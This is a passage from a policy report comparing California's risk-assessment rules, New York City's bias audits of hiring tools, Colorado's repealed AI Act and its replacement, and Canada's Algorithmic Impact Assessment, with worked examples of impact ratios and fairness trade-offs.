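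| Significant decisions | Included insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services | These are gone |
| Observation and profiling | Covered behavioural advertising and public places generally | Covers work, education and sensitive locations |
| Training | Covered systems capable of certain uses, including deepfakes and generative models | Depends on intended use; deepfakes and generative models are gone |
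| Risks that outweigh benefits | A ban on the processing | A statement that the goal is to restrict or prohibit it |
| Regular filing | Abridged assessments | Counts, categories and an attestation |
| Time to hand over a full report | 10 business days | 30 calendar days |

The agency estimated that the cuts would reduce the whole package's direct cost to businesses over ten years from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Risk assessments account for $621 million of the lower figure, or 13%. The package's new annual cybersecurity audits account for 71%.

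The changes to risk assessments contributed little to the saving. The California Privacy Protection Agency expected 2% fewer firms to need an assessment and each assessment to take 10% fewer hours, which together would lower the cost of assessments by about 12%. Most of the saving must have come from the other rules. The agency expected only 5,233 firms, a tenth of the businesses in its estimate, to be subject to the separate rules on notices and opt-outs for automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

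The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the agency had removed requirements and delayed the audits. The calculation covers only the money businesses would save from less cybercrime. It does not measure whether risk assessments would prevent an unfair rejection or an intrusive use of data.

### The case for and against the cuts

Business groups argued that the agency was trying to regulate AI without permission. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the November 2024 draft exceeded the agency's authority and conflicted with rights and exemptions in existing law. Governor Gavin Newsom also pressed for changes, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*.

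The assessment rules also faced a constitutional objection. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court upheld a block on a California requirement that online services report how their products might harm children. The court thought the requirement probably violated free speech by forcing companies to give opinions on contested questions. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) describes the May 2025 revisions as addressing possible constitutional defects in the assessment rules. This could help explain why businesses no longer have to document harms or submit abridged assessments, although the agency said it was simplifying the rules.

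Privacy advocates replied that the original draft was well within the agency's powers. In a joint comment with other groups, ACLU California Action (2025) pointed out that the act directs the agency to make businesses submit risk assessments, with the goal of restricting or prohibiting processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. The advocates have the better argument on this point, because the act refers to submitting an assessment, and a count of assessments is much less than that.

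Their broader complaint was that the agency gave up too much. Consumer Reports (2025) welcomed some changes in the May draft, including a requirement to tell people how a business would decide their case if they opted out of ADMT, but objected to the narrower scope overall. In *CPPA Votes to Adopt Weak Cybersecurity, Risk Assessments, and ADMT Regulations* (2025), published after the final vote, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, called the rules "significantly watered down" and blamed lobbying by large technology companies.

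The cuts need not be permanent. The agency wrote that it might revisit its definitions of ADMT and significant decision in later rules.

### Enforcement in 2026

Breaking the rules can cost a business up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves the data of someone the business knows is under 16. The total can be large when a violation affects thousands of people.

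In July 2026 the agency began its first audit of a whole sector, covering transport, delivery and other gig economy platforms, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit*. It is examining how they handle customers' and workers' personal information. Under the final assessment rules, using software to set a self-employed courier's pay can count as a significant decision, but using it only to assign deliveries does not, because the agency limited the part of the definition about assigning work to employees. A platform that systematically observes couriers to infer their reliability would still need an assessment.

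Hertz agreed in November to pay $1.55 million and change its privacy practices, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The agency is therefore enforcing the wider act, but it is too early to judge how it enforces the assessment duty. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess their older processing, and the agency may not receive its first filings until the following spring.

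## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Unlike California, New York City requires a comparison of how hiring software treats men and women, but it requires little else. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use certain hiring or promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

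### Which tools and jobs count

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation about a candidate. Such software is covered only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when an employer screens people for a job or a promotion. The law does not cover spreadsheets or junk mail filters.

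Most disputes about coverage will be about what "substantially assist" means. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for instance by a recruiter. This is still broader than California's definition, which excludes software whenever a person is properly involved in the decision.

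The law applies to screening at any stage, so a tool that sorts CVs needs an audit even if a manager makes the final choice. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that a tool that searches a CV bank for people to invite to apply does not need one, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The job must usually be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to a city office.

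The employer must make sure an audit has taken place. The company that sells the software has no duty under the law, although it can hire an independent auditor and give the results to its customers.

Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

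### How the audit works

If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group. If it scores them, the auditor calculates a scoring rate for each group instead. The auditor then compares the groups' rates using an impact ratio.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | People in the group who advance ÷ everyone in the group who applied |
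| Scoring rate | People in the group who score above the median for all applicants ÷ everyone in the group who received a score |
| Impact ratio | The group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate |

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply to a company that uses software to choose whom to interview. The software picks 120 men and 63 women. The selection rate is 120/400, or 30%, for men and 63/300, or 21%, for women. Men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1.00. The women's is 21/30, or 0.70.

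The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, then for combinations such as Black women and Asian men. The law does not require a test for age or disability. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, summarises earlier research that found industry lobbying helped shape this narrow focus.

An audit based on scoring rates can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. The required calculation would not show this disparity because it divides applicants at the median, regardless of the employer's cut-off.

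The auditor must normally use historical data, which are records of how the tool has assessed real candidates. Several employers can pool their records, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. When there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP's only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where it came from and why the auditor used it. Auditors may not guess applicants' sex or race, so anyone who leaves those questions blank is excluded from the calculation.

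### Publication and fines

The employer must post a summary on the employment section of its website before using the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race was unknown, and the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must also post the date it started using the tool. Both must stay online for at least six months after the last use.

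The city does not approve auditors. An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, does not work for the employer or the vendor, and has no significant financial interest in either. Employers do not have to send the audit to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

Fines under the law are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. The Rules of the City of New York set the standard amounts at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. At those rates, an employer fined for each of 30 days of use without an audit would owe $43,725. A large company could easily afford that, but missed notices to thousands of candidates would cost far more.

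### What counts as a bad result

Under a long-standing US federal guideline, if a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection process disadvantages the group. In the example, four fifths of 30% is 24%, so the company would have had to interview 72 women to reach the threshold, nine more than it did.

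The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called the four-fifths guideline "merely a rule of thumb". A hiring tool can have an impact ratio below 0.8 without discriminating, or discriminate with a ratio above it.

New York City adopted the impact ratio but not the threshold. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has done what Local Law 144 requires and may keep using the tool under that law. The law does not define an acceptable ratio or require employers to reduce a disparity that an audit finds. It also does not require a broader impact assessment like the one Colorado enacted and later repealed. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the city's Commission on Human Rights handles claims under the city's own discrimination law.

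A threshold would also be unreliable when few people apply. If a small firm interviews 6 of 20 men and 3 of 15 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.67, but interviewing one more of the women would raise it to 0.89. If the software gave men and women the same odds, the gap of 9 percentage points in the larger example would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, while a similar gap at the small firm would not be unusual.

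One applicant can greatly change a small group's impact ratio, even in the city's own examples. In one from DCWP, a hypothetical tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women score above the median, which gives the group an impact ratio of 0.67, but if a third had done so, the ratio would have been 1.00.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but those four women make up 2.4%, so the auditor must include theirs. In the city's other illustration, with 2,571 applicants, the only impact ratio below 0.8 is for 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. They make up less than 1% of the data, so the auditor could leave out their ratio, although the employer would still have to publish their number and selection rate. The exclusion rule therefore depends on a group's share of the data,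 even though the ratio is unreliable because the group has few people in it.

With large samples, by contrast, the impact ratio can look acceptable even when chance almost certainly does not explain the difference in selection rates. This happens, for example, if an employer selects 30% of 10,000 men and 27% of 10,000 women, which gives a ratio of 0.90.

### Equal selection or equal errors

The impact ratio compares how often each group gets through, but not whether the software chose qualified applicants. An auditor could instead compare the groups' error rates, meaning the share of qualified applicants the software rejects and the share of unqualified ones it lets through. In general, a tool cannot have both equal selection rates and equal error rates if the share of applicants who are qualified differs between groups.

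Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for an engineering job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The table shows two ways of setting up the software.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 70 |
| Selected with equal error rates | 45 (40 qualified, 5 not) | 31 (24 qualified, 7 not) |
| Selected with equal selection rates | 45 (40 qualified, 5 not) | 45 (29 qualified, 16 not) |

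With equal error rates, the software rejects 20% of the qualified applicants in each group and accepts 10% of the unqualified ones, so a qualified woman has the same chance of being accepted as a qualified man. But it accepts 31% of all women and 45% of all men, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.69, below four fifths.

The company could lower the pass mark for women until 45 of them pass. The impact ratio would then be 1.00, but the software would reject 3% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. It would also pass 23% of unqualified women and 10% of unqualified men.

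Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of qualified people the software selects, and *f* the share of unqualified people it selects. The group's selection rate is *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (*b*₁ − *b*₂)(*t* − *f*). In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or *t* equals *f*, which would make the software useless because it would select qualified and unqualified people equally often. A perfect tool would select all 50 qualified men and all 30 qualified women, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.60.

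Which measure is fairer depends partly on where the base rates come from. If "qualified" means that managers gave similar people good ratings in the past, and those managers underrated women, then the figure of 30 is too low and equalising the error rates would preserve the managers' bias. Selection rates are also much easier to measure, because an employer knows whom it interviewed but seldom learns whether the people it rejected could have done the job. For a public audit of many employers, the city's choice of selection rates is reasonable, as long as readers treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate.

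### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues describe the study in their own paper and count 13 distinct audit reports. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8.

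An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring its duties. Visitors to the website cannot tell which, so Wright and colleagues did not conclude that these employers were breaking the law. They call this situation "null compliance."

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits of any employer over about 18 months and presented their paper in June 2025 at FAccT, a research conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Much of that software includes some automated assessment, but not all of it would need an audit.

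In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the much more favorable figure in *Null Compliance*, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios and one low ratio puts an audit in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

Missing data makes even these results hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could affect the results by assuming that all of these applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them.

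In the example with 400 men and 300 women, suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 63/400, or about 16%, and their impact ratio would drop from 0.70 to 0.53. If the software selected all of them instead, the women's rate would be 163/400, or about 41%, which is higher than the men's.

Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 on this assumption. That is a worst case, as the researchers acknowledge, because the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The law's ban on guessing applicants' race or sex protects them from some errors, but it also leaves this gap open. (The EU has approached the shortage of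 data differently, by permitting some use of sensitive data in bias tests.)

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. At least one auditor used a random number function to generate scores for fake applicants, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Only 16% of the reports used test data. When reports used pooled historical data, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports seemed to include results from the same analyses.

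Employers also missed some of the simpler requirements. The researchers could not find the date of first use, which employers must publish, in 86% of the audits. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024. The other employers would have needed a new audit unless they had stopped using their tools.

### How employers can stay outside the law

An employer decides for itself whether its software meets the definition. It does not have to register the tool, record its reasoning or tell the city if it concludes that the law does not apply. The decision often depends on how much weight recruiters give a score, which outsiders cannot see.

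The test for weight can also give odd results. If an employer bases 49% of its decision on a software score and 51% on a recruiter's interview, it needs no audit unless it also uses the score to overrule the recruiter, because the interview counts for more. Another employer gives the score 24% and four other criteria 19% each. That score has about half the influence, but the employer needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria.

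The law still covers an employer whose software rejects people before anybody reads their applications, because the employer is relying on the software alone for those people, even if recruiters review the other applicants later. But an employer could give recruiters the full list of applicants, tell them to treat the score as one factor among several, and conclude that the law does not apply. The recruiters might then interview only the applicants with the highest scores.

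A low impact ratio published on a company's website could attract journalists and lawyers, while a missing audit attracts attention only if someone knows that the company uses the software. This probably discourages employers from reading the definition broadly.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the system was ineffective.

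DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received two in two years. State auditors tested the complaint process with twelve calls to 311, the city's hotline, which routed only three correctly. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law and produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

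Even a working hotline would probably not bring in many complaints, because DCWP asks people to give the name and type of the tool. Rejected candidates whose employer never sent a notice have the strongest grounds for complaint, but they are unlikely to know these details.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that researchers had identified as having published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. No tribunal had confirmed them. Because all 32 companies had published something, the comparison does not show how many others had illegally published nothing.

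DCWP had a formal workbook for investigations and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither when deciding whether these companies had broken the law. Before the review came out, the agency's head at the time told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first".

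DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found. DCWP said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had little basis for judging this because it had received only two complaints and the hotline misdirected most callers.

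### What changed in 2026

The city has made more changes at DCWP, the agency that enforces the law, than to the law itself. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still linked to the 2021 law and the original rule, and showed no amendment to either. The page also offered an online complaint form and listed what people can report: a missing audit, summary or notice.

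Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over DCWP in January. His first priorities were hidden fees, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and delivery workers' pay. The law firm Gibson Dunn's account of his first months, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), describes lawsuits and multimillion-dollar settlements in those areas but does not mention Local Law 144.

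The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine spoke at a City Council hearing on AI on 5 October, a week after setting out a strategy that relied on enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that DCWP had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The firm advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacted them. The new division could give DCWP some of the technical skill it lacked in 2025, but employers still do not have to tell the city which tools they use.

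New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect hiring and work. The study covers only the city government's own employees, so it will not show how many private employers should have published an audit.

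## Colorado's impact assessment duty and its repeal

In May 2024 Colorado enacted the Colorado AI Act, the first comprehensive US state law against discrimination by AI systems. It covered employment, housing, lending, healthcare and other important decisions, whereas New York City's law covers only hiring and promotion. Unlike the city's law, it also required organisations to reduce the bias they found. The legislature repealed the act two years later, before any of its duties had begun. The replacement mostly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions.

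### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. These were decisions about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. The act called such systems high-risk, a term the EU defines differently. A system could count even if a person made the final decision, as long as its output helped them make it and could change the result.

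Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, is the care a careful company would have taken in the same position. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic.

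Developers had to give deployers a summary of the training data, a description of the system's foreseeable limitations, and an account of how they had tested for discrimination and what they had done to reduce it. As far as feasible, they also had to provide any other information deployers needed for their own assessments. Each deployer had to run a risk management programme and assess each system at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification.

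A Denver warehouse company with 300 employees that bought the hiring software described in the first section would have needed to include seven elements in its impact assessment.

| Required content | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Purpose, uses, setting and benefits | Ranks applicants for packing jobs; saves recruiters two days a week |
| Foreseeable discrimination, and steps to reduce it | May mark down older applicants for gaps in their work history; the company removes that factor |
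| Types of input and output | Application forms go in; a score from 0 to 100 comes out |
| Data used to customise the system | Performance ratings of 800 past employees |
| Measures of performance, and known limitations | How often recruiters agree with the score; few past employees had a disability |
| What it tells people | A notice on the application page |
| Monitoring and safeguards after launch | A recruiter rereads 50 rejected applications a month |

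The company had to include in its assessment only what it reasonably knew or could obtain. The act did not require a particular bias test or set a maximum gap in results between groups. But the company also had to review the software every year to ensure it was not causing discrimination, and it probably could not do that without comparing results for different groups.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they had not trained the system on their own data and met other conditions, such as giving consumers any comparable assessment received from the developer.

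### Reports and legal protection

Impact assessments would have stayed private. A deployer would have had to publish a summary of how it managed discrimination risks, but only the attorney general could have demanded the assessment itself, and the state's open records law would not have applied to it.

A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Developers had a similar duty, which also applied if their own testing showed that a system already in use had probably discriminated. These notices would have given the state information that New York City's enforcers lack. But the duty depended on the company deciding that the discrimination was unlawful. If the warehouse company's software rejected 40% of qualified applicants over 50 and 20% of younger ones, its lawyers might have argued that the gap had a legitimate explanation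 and didn't need to be reported.

In return, a company that met its duties was presumed to have used reasonable care. The attorney general could still sue, but would have to rebut the presumption with evidence. The drafting was slightly circular, because to get the presumption a company had to comply with a section that itself contained the duty of care. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent.

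Both protections applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. A rejected applicant could not sue under the act but could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, where a good impact assessment created no presumption in the company's favour.

### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in 2024 with "reservations". In his signing statement, he warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and objected that the act regulated results regardless of intent. Businesses disliked the breadth of the act's risk management and assessment duties, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

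The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. An attempt to amend it failed in the regular 2025 session, and Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again. Legislators agreed only on a delay to 30 June 2026. BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024), which the company later updated, attributes the delay to businesses' concerns about the act's complexity and their readiness to comply.

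In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the suit claims that parts of the act violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The free speech claim resembles the one in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the case that cast doubt on California's rules. The equal protection claim may have been aimed partly at an exception in the definition of discrimination, which let companies use AI to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

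The US Justice Department moved to intervene in the case while the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

Within weeks, legislators replaced the act with SB 26-189, which they passed on 12 May and Polis signed two days later. No court had ruled on whether the 2024 act was constitutional, so the repeal does not settle whether another state could pass a similar law. EPIC thought the change might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the litigation as continuing.

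### The two laws side by side

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This is much broader than California's definition, because the law still covers hiring software even if a recruiter properly reviews its score. The list of consequential decisions no longer includes legal services.

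| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Gone |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | Gone |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year | Gone |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Gone |
| Developer's documentation | Included foreseeable risks, bias testing and safeguards | Covers intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and instructions |
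| Notice before a decision | Described the system and its purpose | States that the company uses ADMT and how to learn more |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | The main reasons and the system's role | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correcting wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
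| Records | Assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for at least three years |

The new law is stricter about what counts as human review, a term the 2024 act left undefined. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output. But a company can now refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, which could matter a great deal to an employer that rejects 5,000 people a month.

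The 2024 act required developers to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable risks, whereas SB 26-189 requires them to disclose only known limitations and risks. If the developer of the hiring software tests it and finds that it marks down older applicants, the developer must tell its customers, but it may have nothing to disclose if it never runs the test.

The attorney general alone enforces both the notice and the documentation duties. Until 2030 he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the law in the first fiscal year, too little to pay for many technical investigations. It assumed the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

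### Assessment or disclosure

EPIC objected that the legislature had removed important safety and testing requirements. It also criticised the exemptions. For example, healthcare organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA are exempt from most of the new duties except when they make employment decisions. EPIC also complained, fairly, that individuals cannot sue under the new law, though they could not sue under the 2024 act either.

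The new law gives people more specific rights after a bad outcome, but the 2024 act was already about outcomes, since it required companies to look for discrimination and deal with it. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore only half right to describe the new law as moving the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes, which supporters of the change see as a better target for regulation.

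Impact assessments and disclosure to individuals reveal different mistakes. Suppose the warehouse company's software rejects a 55-year-old woman because her file wrongly says that an earlier employer fired her. Under SB 26-189, she learns that software played a part and can ask for her data, correct it and request a review. An annual impact assessment would probably never have found that error. But if the software rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones, her own file may contain no errors. Someone would have to compare the two groups to find the pattern, and SB 26-189 doesn't require anyone to do that.

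The two laws share so many notice and correction rights that the legislature could have kept the impact assessment alongside disclosure. Its main reason for dropping the assessment seems to have been the burden on business. There is still a reasonable case for choosing disclosure. Research on DPIAs shows that impact assessments have a thin record of protecting people, and Colorado's would mostly have stayed in company files, while a notice at least reaches the person affected.

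Some assessment duties remain under the separate Colorado Privacy Act, which requires larger businesses to assess certain kinds of profiling, including profiling that could have an unlawful disparate impact. The act does not protect people as employees or job applicants.

### Would liability make companies assess anyway?

One defence of the repeal is that companies will test their software without a law requiring it, because they can still be sued for discrimination. SB 26-189 gives this argument some support by confirming that both developers and deployers may be liable under the state's discrimination laws. It divides liability according to each one's fault, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or advertised.

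The law also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that this calls for an immediate review of contracts with AI vendors. A developer that can no longer pass its own liability to customers has a stronger reason to check its product, although both parties may still buy insurance.

Whether a test pays for itself depends on the chance of a lawsuit. Suppose a proper bias test costs an employer $30,000, the yearly chance of a lawsuit is 2%, and a lawsuit would cost $600,000, split equally between the developer and the employer. If testing and fixing the software halves the chance of a lawsuit, the employer saves an average of $3,000 a year (1% of $300,000), so it would be cheaper not to test. A developer with 200 such customers saves $600,000 a year, so it has good reason to pay for a test.

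These figures are invented, but the difference between the two is realistic. Liability should work best on developers with many customers and on very large employers. It works less well on a mid-sized deployer, the party that knows how its recruiters use the scores.

The chance of a lawsuit is probably low, too, because a rejected applicant sees only their own decision, not the rates for each group. The new notices may help a little, because people will learn that software was involved and can ask for its name. But a lawyer would still need data from the company to show a pattern.

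Liability can even discourage testing. A report showing that the software rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones could become evidence against the company that commissioned it. The company might avoid the test, or have its lawyers run it to try to keep the results confidential. The 2024 act would have left the same risk in private lawsuits, but it would have required the company to assess whether its software might discriminate.

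So liability will probably lead the largest firms to do some testing, but there is little evidence on how much. Unlike an assessment duty, liability will not create a record that the attorney general can ask to see.

### The attorney general's rules

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on explanations after an unfavourable decision, correction of data and human review. The attorney general may also clarify when software "materially influences" a decision. The law firm Davis Polk says the law takes effect that day only if the rules are complete, but the signed text contains no such condition.

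Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, the rules set detailed standards for all these matters and extended duties to "midstream" developers, who come between the original developer and the deployer. A revised draft followed on 6 October.

At the hearing stage, on 26 October, businesses mainly wanted more time to comply. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and the Chamber pointed out that this offer would not bind the office later. Technology and banking groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws, as Law360's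 *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules instead.

After the hearing, the attorney general still had to adopt final rules. They are unlikely to bring back the impact assessment, because he can only implement and clarify the law. But his office asked for comments on the known limitations of AI tools, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A rule on these could determine whether a developer that has never tested its software for bias can tell its customers it knows of no bias.

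## Canada's scored questionnaire for government systems

Canada's federal government requires the kind of impact assessment that Colorado repealed, but only for its own systems. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before it uses software to make or support a decision about a person or a business. The AIA is an online questionnaire that scores the department's answers, and the score determines most of the department's other duties under the directive. The department must publish the results, whereas DPIAs and California's risk assessments usually stay private.

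The directive is a binding government policy, not a statute. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration, launched it in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The latest amendments, from June 2025, increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable and strengthened testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

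### Which systems need an assessment

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* estimates that the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit, admit a traveller or hire a public servant.

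A system counts if it contributes to the decision at any point, even when an officer makes the final choice. A tool that summarises a benefit application for an officer therefore needs an AIA. In California, the same tool would not count as ADMT if the officer properly reviewed its output.

Software that runs on hand-written rules instead of AI is covered if it replaces or assists human judgment. A program that adds up published fees or rejects applicants below a legal minimum age is not. Pilots are covered once they affect real clients.

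The directive does not bind the armed forces or the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. It also excludes national security systems, as well as systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly modified. Departments can ask an internal review board for further exceptions.

### How the score works

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

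| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, people served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System: capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm: whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on rights, health, finances and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data: personal information, sources, sensitivity | 16 | 55 |

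The mitigation answers add up to a separate score of at most 77. Consultations account for 10 of those points, and measures to protect data quality, procedural fairness and privacy account for the other 67.

If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. A lower mitigation score has no effect. The department then expresses the resulting current score as a percentage of 169 to find the impact level.

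| Level | Impact | Percentage | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | 0–43 |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 |
| III | High | 51–75% | 86–127 |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 128–169 |

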